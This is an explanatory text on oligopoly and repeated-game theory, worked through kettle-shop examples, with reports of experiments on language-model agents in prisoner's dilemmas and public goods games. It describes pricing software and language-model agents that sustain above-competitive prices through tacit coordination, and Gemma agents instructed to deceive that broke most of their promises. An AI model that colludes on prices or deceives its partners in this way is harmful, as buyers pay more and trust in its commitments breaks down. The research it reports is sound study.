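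Take prices first, and suppose the shops now sell slightly different kettles, so a shop that raises its price loses only some of its customers. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shops' profits per kettle (price minus unit cost), and let A sell $12 - 2p_A + p_B$ kettles. A's profit is $p_A(12 - 2p_A + p_B)$, and its best response is $p_A = 3 + p_B/4$. If B raises its price by \$1, A should raise its own by 25 cents. When both shops choose at once, each charges \$4 above cost and earns \$32.

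If A posts its price first, knowing that B will respond with $3 + p_A/4$, A's profit becomes $p_A(15 - 1.75p_A)$, which is highest at a price of about \$4.29. B then charges \$4.07. A earns \$32.14 and B earns \$33.15, so A's foresight raises both sellers' profits, but buyers face two higher prices. If B had stayed at \$4, A's price increase would have cut A's profit to \$31.84. B gains more than A because it can undercut a rival that has already raised its price.

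The opposite holds when the shops compete on quantity, as in Cournot competition. Suppose they sell identical kettles and each chooses how many to stock. If the most anyone would pay is \$12 above unit cost, and each extra kettle lowers the price by \$1, A's profit is $q_A(12 - q_A - q_B)$ and its best response is $q_A = 6 - q_B/2$. When both choose at once, each stocks 4 kettles and earns \$4 per kettle, or \$16 in total.

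If A stocks its shelves first and B sees them, A can predict that B will stock half a kettle less for every extra kettle A stocks. A's profit is then $q_A(6 - q_A/2)$, which is highest at 6 kettles. B's best response is 3, so A earns \$18 and B earns \$9. Economists call this leader-follower version Stackelberg competition.

| Kettles stocked (A, B) | Profit per kettle | Shops' profits (A, B) | Buyers' gain |
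|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (4, 4) | \$4 | \$16, \$16 | \$32 |
| A leads, B follows (6, 3) | \$3 | \$18, \$9 | \$40.50 |
| Both try to lead (6, 6) | \$0 | \$0, \$0 | \$72 |
| Joint monopoly (3, 3) | \$6 | \$18, \$18 | \$18 |

The buyers' gain is the total value of the kettles to them minus what they pay. Foresight now makes A more aggressive towards B, and buyers benefit. The advantage depends on A being unable to change its stock later. Once B has settled on 3, A would rather have stocked 4.5, and if B expected A to cut back to that, B would stock more. The advantage also depends on B responding by stocking less, because if both shops stock as much as a leader would, they make nothing.

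Limited reasoning makes the leader's advantage harder to obtain. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, applied Camerer and colleagues' model to two firms that choose both how much to produce and whether to commit early or wait. With realistic numbers of thinking steps, the model rules out the leader-follower equilibrium. Either the firms produce the same amounts as when they choose simultaneously, or the first mover commits to more than that but less than a leader would in that equilibrium.

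### One number for the expected response

Conjectural variations are an older way of writing a firm's expectations into the quantity game. Suppose that each shop expects its rival to change output by $\lambda$ kettles for every extra kettle it stocks itself. A's profit stops rising when

$$12 - q_A - q_B - (1+\lambda)q_A = 0.$$

The first three terms are the profit on one more kettle, and the last is the loss on A's other kettles when the price falls. If both shops hold the same expectation, they stock the same amount $q$, so $12 - (3+\lambda)q = 0$ and

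$$q = \frac{12}{3+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = -1$, each shop expects its rival to replace any kettle it holds back. Each stocks 6, and the price falls to cost, as in perfect competition. At $\lambda = 0$, each expects no reaction and stocks 4, the Cournot result. At $\lambda = 1$, each expects its rival to match any increase, so it sees nothing to gain from expanding. Each stocks 3, as a joint monopoly would.

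The standard objection is that $\lambda$ reduces a dynamic process to one number. If both shops choose once and at the same time, neither can react to the other, so there is no response for $\lambda$ to describe. If they can react, the result should depend on who moves when, what each remembers and how patient each is, and $\lambda$ includes none of this.

Requiring the expectation to be correct doesn't solve the problem. A shop with expectation $\lambda$ has the best response $(12 - q)/(2+\lambda)$ when its rival stocks $q$, so it changes its own stock by $-1/(2+\lambda)$ for each extra kettle the rival stocks. The expectation matches this response only when $\lambda = -1$. Joint monopoly in this example depends on the shops expecting $\lambda = 1$, but shops with that expectation would respond to an extra kettle by cutting their own stock by a third of a kettle.

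The usual reply is that $\lambda$ is still a useful measure of conduct, even if it describes nobody's beliefs. If each shop stocks 3.5 kettles, then $\lambda = 12/3.5 - 3 \approx 0.43$, which places the market between Cournot competition and joint monopoly. This measures how far the sellers hold back but doesn't explain why. They might fear later retaliation, or they might use software that follows the other shop's prices. The estimate is also sensitive to costs. If the true gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the unit cost were \$10.50 instead of \$12, the same stock levels would be ordinary Cournot competition, with $\lambda = 0$.

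### Pricing software that reacts

Sellers that use pricing software may actually respond to a rival's prices in the way the rival expects. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers could change prices within hours, while others did so only daily or weekly. The faster retailers reacted to price changes by slower ones and tended to charge less for the same products.

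Brown and MacKay's model shows how this can raise prices without collusion. A slow retailer, like shop A, posts its price first and knows that a faster rival will see it and respond, so a price cut wins few customers for long. It therefore charges more than it would if both chose at once. The faster rival undercuts it somewhat but still charges more than the competitive price. Neither has to punish the other for past behaviour or turn down a profitable price cut.

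Software can have a similar effect when it sets one firm's price as a function of another's. In the differentiated kettle example, if B's software always matches A's price, A sells $12 - p_A$ kettles and earns most by charging the joint-monopoly price of \$6 above cost. Each shop then earns \$36 instead of \$32. Exact matching is an extreme case, but it shows why a promise to match a competitor's price can be bad for buyers. A language-model agent that expected its rival to follow a price rise would have the same reason to raise its price first.

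This makes it harder to judge pricing software by looking for hidden agreements or threats. Prices can exceed the competitive level because of how often each firm updates them and what information its software uses. A rule against communication between sellers would change neither.

### Do language models cooperate less when they reason more?

Several experiments vary how much a language model reasons before it acts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a public goods game for four players. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so a player does best by keeping them, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

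OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. The model also contributed much less often when asked to reflect on its first answer and respond again.

Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, running each game 100 times per model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

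| Models (without, with reasoning) | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every family, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude still cooperated more than 90% of the time with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without it. Reasoning length is therefore a poor predictor of a model's behavior unless one also knows which model it is.

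These results are also little evidence of how well the models predict other players. In both games, the selfish choice scores best whatever the other players do, so better predictions shouldn't change it. The goal that the model adopts may change instead. The instructions didn't tell the models to maximise their own points, but in one of the GPT-4o trials, the model listed five reasoning steps and the last was ensuring self-interest. A model that treats the game as a problem of maximising its own score will reach the same answer as a one-step thinker in the cognitive-hierarchy model.

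The models did respond to each other when the game lasted ten rounds. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, but GPT-4o's decline outweighed o1's increase. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate fell from about 57% to below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents reward and punish one another. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away.

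Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in the original human experiment. Those running on the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Changing the game's parameters and describing it as a story did little to change this difference. In their explanations, agents whose cooperation collapsed more often cited the Nash equilibrium or the advantage of free-riding, while agents that kept cooperating more often mentioned the group's benefit and their influence on others.

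OpenAI's o3-mini went the other way. Its average contributions increased from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But average payoffs fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens a round, and punishments became more common relative to rewards. The figures for the high setting come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of a trend. In that run, the agents contributed more than half their tokens but averaged less per round than the 40 each they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

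## Repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation

If the kettle shops set their prices only once, each earns more with a low price, whatever the other charges. If they set prices every month, B's later prices can depend on what A charges now, so A may lose more than it gains by undercutting B.

### How patient the sellers must be

The grim trigger is the simplest strategy that makes undercutting costly. A shop that uses it prices high until either shop prices low, then prices low forever. If B plays this strategy, A can price high and earn 3 every month, or undercut and earn 5 once, followed by 1 a month.

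A's choice depends on its discount factor $\delta$, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the next period's payoff counts against this period's. Let $\pi_C$ be the profit from cooperating with the other seller, $\pi_D$ the profit in the month of the deviation, and $\pi_P$ the profit during the punishment. Cooperation pays at least as well if

$$\frac{\pi_C}{1-\delta} \ge \pi_D + \frac{\delta\,\pi_P}{1-\delta},$$

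which rearranges to

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D - \pi_P}.$$

For the kettle shops, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The threat is credible because, once both shops price low, neither gains by raising its price alone. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the game continues. If A values all months equally but the street has a 10% chance each month of closing for good, then $\delta = 0.9$.

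Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a market with four sellers of slightly different products, which makes a more realistic test. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller $i$'s share of the potential buyers is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{4(2-p_j)}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The profits are as follows.

| Situation | Price | Seller's profit |
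|---|---|---|
| All four charge the competitive price | 1.33 | 0.082 |
| All four charge the joint-monopoly price | 2.05 | 0.201 |
| One undercuts, three stay at 2.05 | 1.61 | 0.355 for the undercutter, 0.103 for each rival |

The most profitable undercut is a price of 1.61. The threshold is (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56. With two sellers and the same demand formula, the threshold would be about 0.39, because an undercutter then takes customers from one rival instead of three.

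Sellers who are too impatient to hold the monopoly price can still hold a lower one. At a price of 1.70, each of the four would earn 0.163, about two-thirds of the way from competitive to monopoly profit, and the threshold would fall to about 0.33. Buyers lose in either case. Fewer than 2% of potential buyers go without the product at the competitive price, compared with 24% at the monopoly price.

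The discount factor needed for cooperation depends on how long rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. If they take four periods, the undercutter collects 0.355 four times before the punishment begins, and $\delta^4$ has to reach 0.56, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.87. Fast pricing software shortens this delay. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm that can respond within a day has a discount factor of about 0.9999. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop such firms from cooperating with each other, unless the software itself has a short-sighted objective. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, for example, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) set their agents' patience by specifying in the prompt the length of time over which to maximise profit.

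### When sellers cannot see a price cut

A seller can only punish a deviation that it detects. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that somebody produced too much or that demand was weak. In their model, the firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, compete normally for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The price wars are still necessary, because if the firms excused every low price, each could safely overproduce. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) analysed the reverse case, in which sales are public and prices are secret. They credit the economist George Stigler with raising the problem in 1964.

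Suppose the kettle shops can't see each other's prices and one month in ten is so slow that nobody buys a kettle. A shop that sells nothing can't tell whether the month was slow or its rival undercut it. Treat the payoffs in the original table as averages that already include slow months, and let $\delta$ be 0.9. If the shops respond to a month without sales with one month of low prices, undercutting is still profitable, because it gains 2 now and costs at most 2 next month, which is worth only 1.8 today. Two months of low prices would deter it. Each shop would then earn the equivalent of a steady 2.71 a month, compared with 3 if prices were visible. The grim trigger would be worse even for the sellers, because the first slow month would end cooperation for good and reduce the equivalent to 2.05 a month.

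The shops either sell or don't, so they can adjust only the length of the punishment. Green and Porter's firms see a whole range of prices, so they can also adjust how low the price must fall to trigger it. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that in the best symmetric arrangement, the firms can divide the possible prices into two sets and only ever produce one of two quantities. After each period, they start again on the best equilibrium or switch to the worst, depending on which set the price falls in. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation of why milder punishments don't help. To deter cheating, they have to follow a wider range of prices, which is worse at separating cheating from bad luck. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), by the same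 economists, extended this "bang-bang" property, the use of only extreme rewards and punishments, to a more general class of games.

Mistakes cause similar trouble for tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If two such players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. If every move has the same chance of going wrong, however small, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes. In the kettle game this gives each shop an average of 2.25 per round. A more forgiving version, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, returns to mutual cooperation sooner.

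*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports this in copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Pairs played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of moves were reversed at random. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 each had concluded that the other wouldn't return to cooperation, so both defected for the rest of the game. Agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after 9% of joint defections without messages and 22% with them. Messages helped because these agents nearly always kept their promises to cooperate. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of theirs.

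### What the folk theorem leaves open

The grim trigger supports high prices in every period, but similar threats can support a wide range of other outcomes. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Suppose some pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than it could secure if the others did their worst. If the players are patient enough and can see each other's actions, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game gives them those same average payoffs. Games with three or more players need a further condition, which ensures that the group can punish one player while rewarding the others for doing so. The proof has the players follow the chosen pattern and punish anyone who departs from it.

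Either kettle shop can guarantee itself 1 by pricing low, so any feasible pair of averages above 1 qualifies. For example, B could price high every month while A undercuts it every second month, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 in a permanent price war, so this arrangement can last if both shops have a discount factor of at least 0.85. A strategy that makes such a lopsided deal the other player's best response is called extortion. Both shops pricing low forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

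The folk theorem therefore identifies which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which will occur. Raising the discount factor adds equilibria without removing the competitive one. How two pricing agents behave depends on how they start, what they expect of each other and how they learn. For example, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that agents in an infinitely repeated donation game who can't see one another's full records can sustain cooperation if recipients report truthfully on how donors treated them. Experiments were still needed to find out whether language-model agents would do this or all end up defecting.

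### A known last round

Now suppose both shops know that the street will close after ten months. In month 10 neither has future profits to protect, so both price low. Nothing they do in month 9 can change this, so neither has a reason to price high then. The same argument applies to month 8 and so on back to the first month. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and the collapse of cooperation it predicts is known as unravelling.

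Each step back requires another layer of shared knowledge. To price low in month 10, A only has to understand its own payoffs. To give up on cooperation in month 9, A must also know that B is rational and will therefore price low in month 10 regardless. In month 8, A must know that B knows that A is rational. Reasoning all the way back to month 1 takes nine such layers. That is far more than the one or two steps of thinking that Camerer and colleagues found in people, and de Weerd and colleagues' agents gained little from going beyond two orders of theory of mind.

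Level-k reasoning shows what happens when shops reason through fewer steps. If a level-0 shop plays the grim trigger for all ten months without thinking about the end, a level-1 shop's best response is to price high for nine months and undercut in the tenth. This earns 32, compared with 30 for never undercutting and 14 for undercutting in the first month. A level-2 shop expects this and undercuts in month 9. Each further level undercuts one month earlier, so only a level-10 shop does so in month 1. Even a shop that can reason this far expects to earn more by waiting if it thinks its rival can't.

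People behave more like the lower levels. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that between 10% and 20% of people still cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma when they know its length. *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among language-model agents, treats it as a sign that players are learning backward induction when they first defect earlier from one match to the next.

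Cooperation unravels only when the players know which round is the last. If each month might be the last but usually isn't, there is always some future to protect, and the patience threshold applies again. Hiding the length of a game therefore changes the theoretical prediction. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models which could exchange messages cooperated in 89% to 95% of moves through round 15 of a game with the kettle shops' payoffs. The game always ended after round 15, but the models weren't told this. Their cooperation was compatible with equilibrium play, so it isn't evidence that they failed at backward induction.

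### How language models play repeated games

Experiments can test whether language models' cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation. If it does, the models should stop cooperating with a partner that defects, and cooperate less when few further interactions are likely.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. All these models are now very old. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at first, but after its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. This resembles the grim trigger strategy. But GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, so it retaliated without taking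 account of the future rounds that make retaliation useful. It became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round. In their tournaments, which used the kettle shops' payoffs, two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model played against each other and ten classic strategies. They told the models this chance and had them maximise their total score. Between phases, strategies gained or lost copies according to how well they had scored.

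| Models | Chance of ending each round | Google model cooperates | OpenAI model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5, so the grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance of ending is 10% or 25% but not when it is 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the 75% tournament, where it had the least reason to, and it died out. Its 95.7% cooperation rate there mainly reflects how it opened a match, since the average match lasted only 1.3 rounds. In a sample of the models' written reasons from that tournament, 146 of Gemini's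 148 mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between the rates mean little.

In a further tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined the two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, along with a random player and a program that guessed its opponent's strategy. When each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 62.6% of the time right after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini.

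Affonso's study is much larger, with 25 models and 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 16 mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, once each. Comparing how each model responds to its partner's last move is fairer.

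| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

Claude and Gemini both retaliated against defection, but they behaved differently at the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is the best response to tit-for-tat or the grim trigger, which were among Gemini's opponents, and it requires only one step of the reasoning behind unravelling. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round, giving up the extra points. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not apply backward induction to such choices. Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model,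 fitted no known strategy. It cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

A model may also respond to the description of a game without working out what the description implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 2024, in a public goods game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But they didn't cut their contributions in the final round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. Teo concludes that the models associate open-ended games with cooperation and don't reason back from the end.

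A longer future does not reliably increase cooperation. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance of another round in a repeated trust game from 70% to 95%. For most models, payoffs peaked at about 92.5%, where cooperation was also near its highest. Above that, some models did better and others worse. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that in most cases language-model agents cooperated less in repeated games than in one-off ones. Both results are compatible with the folk theorem, under which a longer future makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

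Some models cooperate even where retaliation can't work. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. When partners were shuffled, so that a player couldn't count on meeting the same partner again, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models did so more than 80% of the time. If pricing agents behaved like this, hiding each seller's prices from the others would remove the threat of punishment but might not lower prices.

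## Influencing how another agent learns

Tit-for-tat gives a rival a reason to cooperate, but agents that learn by trial and error first have to find such a strategy. While two shops are learning this way, the prices shop A charges this month also affect the strategy shop B will have learned by next month. Opponent shaping means acting to steer what another agent learns to do.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

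A naive learner repeatedly makes small changes to its strategy that would raise its own payoff if the other agent's strategy stayed fixed. Suppose both kettle shops learn this way and start with random prices. As long as neither shop's prices depend on what the other charged before, a low price always earns more, so both shops shift towards low prices. A shop would learn to price high only if its rival rewarded it for doing so, and neither has learned to do that.

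Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored −1 if they cooperated and −2 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 0 and the other player −3. Each agent could base its move on the result of the previous round, which was enough to represent tit-for-tat, but the pairs ended up defecting almost constantly, with an average score of −1.98 per round. Joint defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so neither agent then had a reason to change its strategy.

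### What LOLA adds

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the initials of the paper's title. Under this rule, A maximises the profit it would earn after B had taken one more naive learning step. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the adjustable numbers that define the two strategies, and let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the shops' long-run profits. A changes its strategy by

$$\Delta\theta_A = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_B}V_A)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B.$$

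Here $\nabla$ stands for the rate at which a quantity changes as the numbers in its subscript change. The first term is the effect of A's strategy on A's profit, multiplied by a step size $\delta$. A naive learner's update consists of this term alone. The rest of the formula concerns B's learning. $\nabla_{\theta_B}V_A$ is the effect of B's strategy on A's profit, $\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B$ is the effect of A's strategy on the direction in which B will learn, and $\eta$ is the step size A assumes for B. The product is large when A can turn B's next step in a direction that benefits A.

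For example, suppose A copies B's last price with probability $m$ and otherwise prices low, while B prices high with probability $q$ regardless of the past. Their long-run average profits are

$$V_A = 1 + 4q - mq - mq^2, \qquad V_B = 1 - q + 4mq - mq^2.$$

When $m$ and $q$ are both 0.5, copying more often lowers A's profit at a rate of 0.75, so a naive learner would copy less. But A's profit rises at a rate of 3 as B prices high more often, and more copying raises B's incentive to price high, also at a rate of 3. The shaping term is therefore $9\eta$, which exceeds the direct loss if $\eta$ is above about 0.08.

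The extra term doesn't favour cooperation in every game. If the shops can't base their prices on what happened earlier, it also pushes A towards low prices, because B's gain from undercutting rises from 1 to 2 when A's price is high. To shape a rival towards high prices, a shop needs a strategy that responds to what the rival has done.

In the repeated game, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this surprised the researchers. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54. The LOLA agent scored higher, but the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner.

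Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's network parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with only about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour.

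### When both agents try to shape

LOLA's formula assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to this assumption, since each agent pushes ahead expecting the other to give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that it can move agents away from stable outcomes that naive learning would preserve. Foerster and colleagues tried to correct the assumption with an agent that expected its partner to use LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, which averaged −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other, which averaged −1.04 each.

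Other methods train the shaping agent over many of its rival's learning steps, without using a formula for the next one. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) let a naive learner update after every batch of games, while the shaping agent updates only after a long series of batches. The shaper's rewards then include the effects of its early play on the naive learner's later play, and it doesn't need to know the learner's rule. A single action in a batch of $n$ games changes the naive learner's next update by only about $1/n$ as much as it would if the learner updated on that game alone. But that update affects all $n$ games in the next batch, so the method credits the action with later rewards from all of them.

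Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a network to discover the learning rule itself. The finished rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoff table, not its rival's strategy, parameters or rewards. In tournaments with a range of established shaping methods, played on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and four other small games, it had the highest normalised average score. It also ranked first when each method played against itself. The self-play result is weaker evidence about self-interested agents than it appears, because whenever the rule trained against a copy of itself, the researchers credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs, which removes most of the conflict between them.

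### Extortion

Dharna and colleagues describe a second surprise. A successor to LOLA called M-FOS, which needs no explicit model of its opponent, learned a form of extortion that Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, had derived mathematically. With the kettle shops' payoffs, A can force the relation

$$s_A - 1 = \chi\,(s_B - 1),$$

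where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shops' long-run average profits, 1 is the profit from joint defection, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. Whatever B does, A's gain over joint defection is $\chi$ times B's. One strategy that enforces a factor of 3 is:

| Last month's prices | Chance that A prices high |
|---|---|
| Both high | 11/13 (85%) |
| A high, B low | 1/2 (50%) |
| A low, B high | 7/26 (27%) |
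| Both low | 0 |

If B always prices high, A undercuts it in 4 months out of 11 on average. B earns nothing in those months and 3 in each of the other 7, an average of about 1.91, while A averages about 3.73. If B always prices low, A eventually does so too, and each gets 1. Every strategy in between leaves B with less than 1.91, so full cooperation is B's best response even though A regularly undercuts it. A longer memory doesn't help B, because A responds only to the previous month. There is a limit to how greedy A can be, because as $\chi$ rises, B's profit from full cooperation falls towards the 1 it would get by always pricing low, and B has less reason to cooperate. At $\chi = 1$ the shares are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

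Extortion works best on a partner that adapts to increase its own payoff. If B keeps making small changes that raise its own profit, each one raises A's profit by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner against an extortion factor of 5, and in every run the partner ended up giving the extortioner the maximum payoff. They didn't prove that this always happens.

A partner, B, that thinks about why A behaves this way can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their payoffs, in the hope that A will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But refusal works only if A can change its strategy in response. If A has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, B only loses money by holding out. Similarly, among De Weerd and colleagues' negotiators,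 an agent that understood that its partner might walk away made concessions to a stubborn partner that modelled nothing.

People respond to extortion in much the way the theory predicts, at least when they know they are playing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the games were long enough and the volunteers knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged a higher payoff than joint cooperation would have given them.

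Two fixed extortioners, however, gain nothing from each other. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that if each player insists on twice the other's gain, both gains must be zero. William Press suggests a way out using the same mathematics, which also lets a player fix its rival's average payoff anywhere between 1 and 3. For example, a kettle shop can hold its rival's average at 3, whatever the rival does, by pricing high every time after both did, half the time after its rival undercut it or both priced low, and three-quarters of the time after it undercut its rival. If both shops do this, neither can gain by undercutting, and each can still punish the other by lowering the other's average.

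### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues showed how learners might get from extortion to cooperation without anyone programming them to shape each other. Their agents trained on the 100-round games described earlier, half against other learners and half against fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. One training method was advantage actor-critic, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, which was new, the agent's network predicts how the game will continue and the agent favours actions with better predicted results. Under both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

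To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, so that it learned to adapt to its partner within a game.
2. They froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the newcomer learned to exploit this by steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. The newcomer averaged about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with actor-critic.
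3. They took two agents that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and training then reinforced the change.

This is consistent with Sigmund and Nowak's point, because their extortioners never change, whereas each of these agents also learned and could be extorted. Pressure from each agent made cooperation more profitable for the other, so both became more cooperative as they adapted.

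Two further experiments tested whether the agents' uncertainty about their partners mattered. In the first, the researchers told each agent either its partner's exact strategy, if that strategy was fixed, or that the partner was another learner. In the second, the agents trained only against another learner. Both experiments ended in joint defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents have to practise inferring who they are playing, because this makes them adaptable and therefore open to pressure. An agent that knows when it is facing another learner can adapt only to fixed strategies and defect against the learner. The second experiment is harder to interpret for the predictive method, because the researchers also replaced that method's initial training data with games of random moves.

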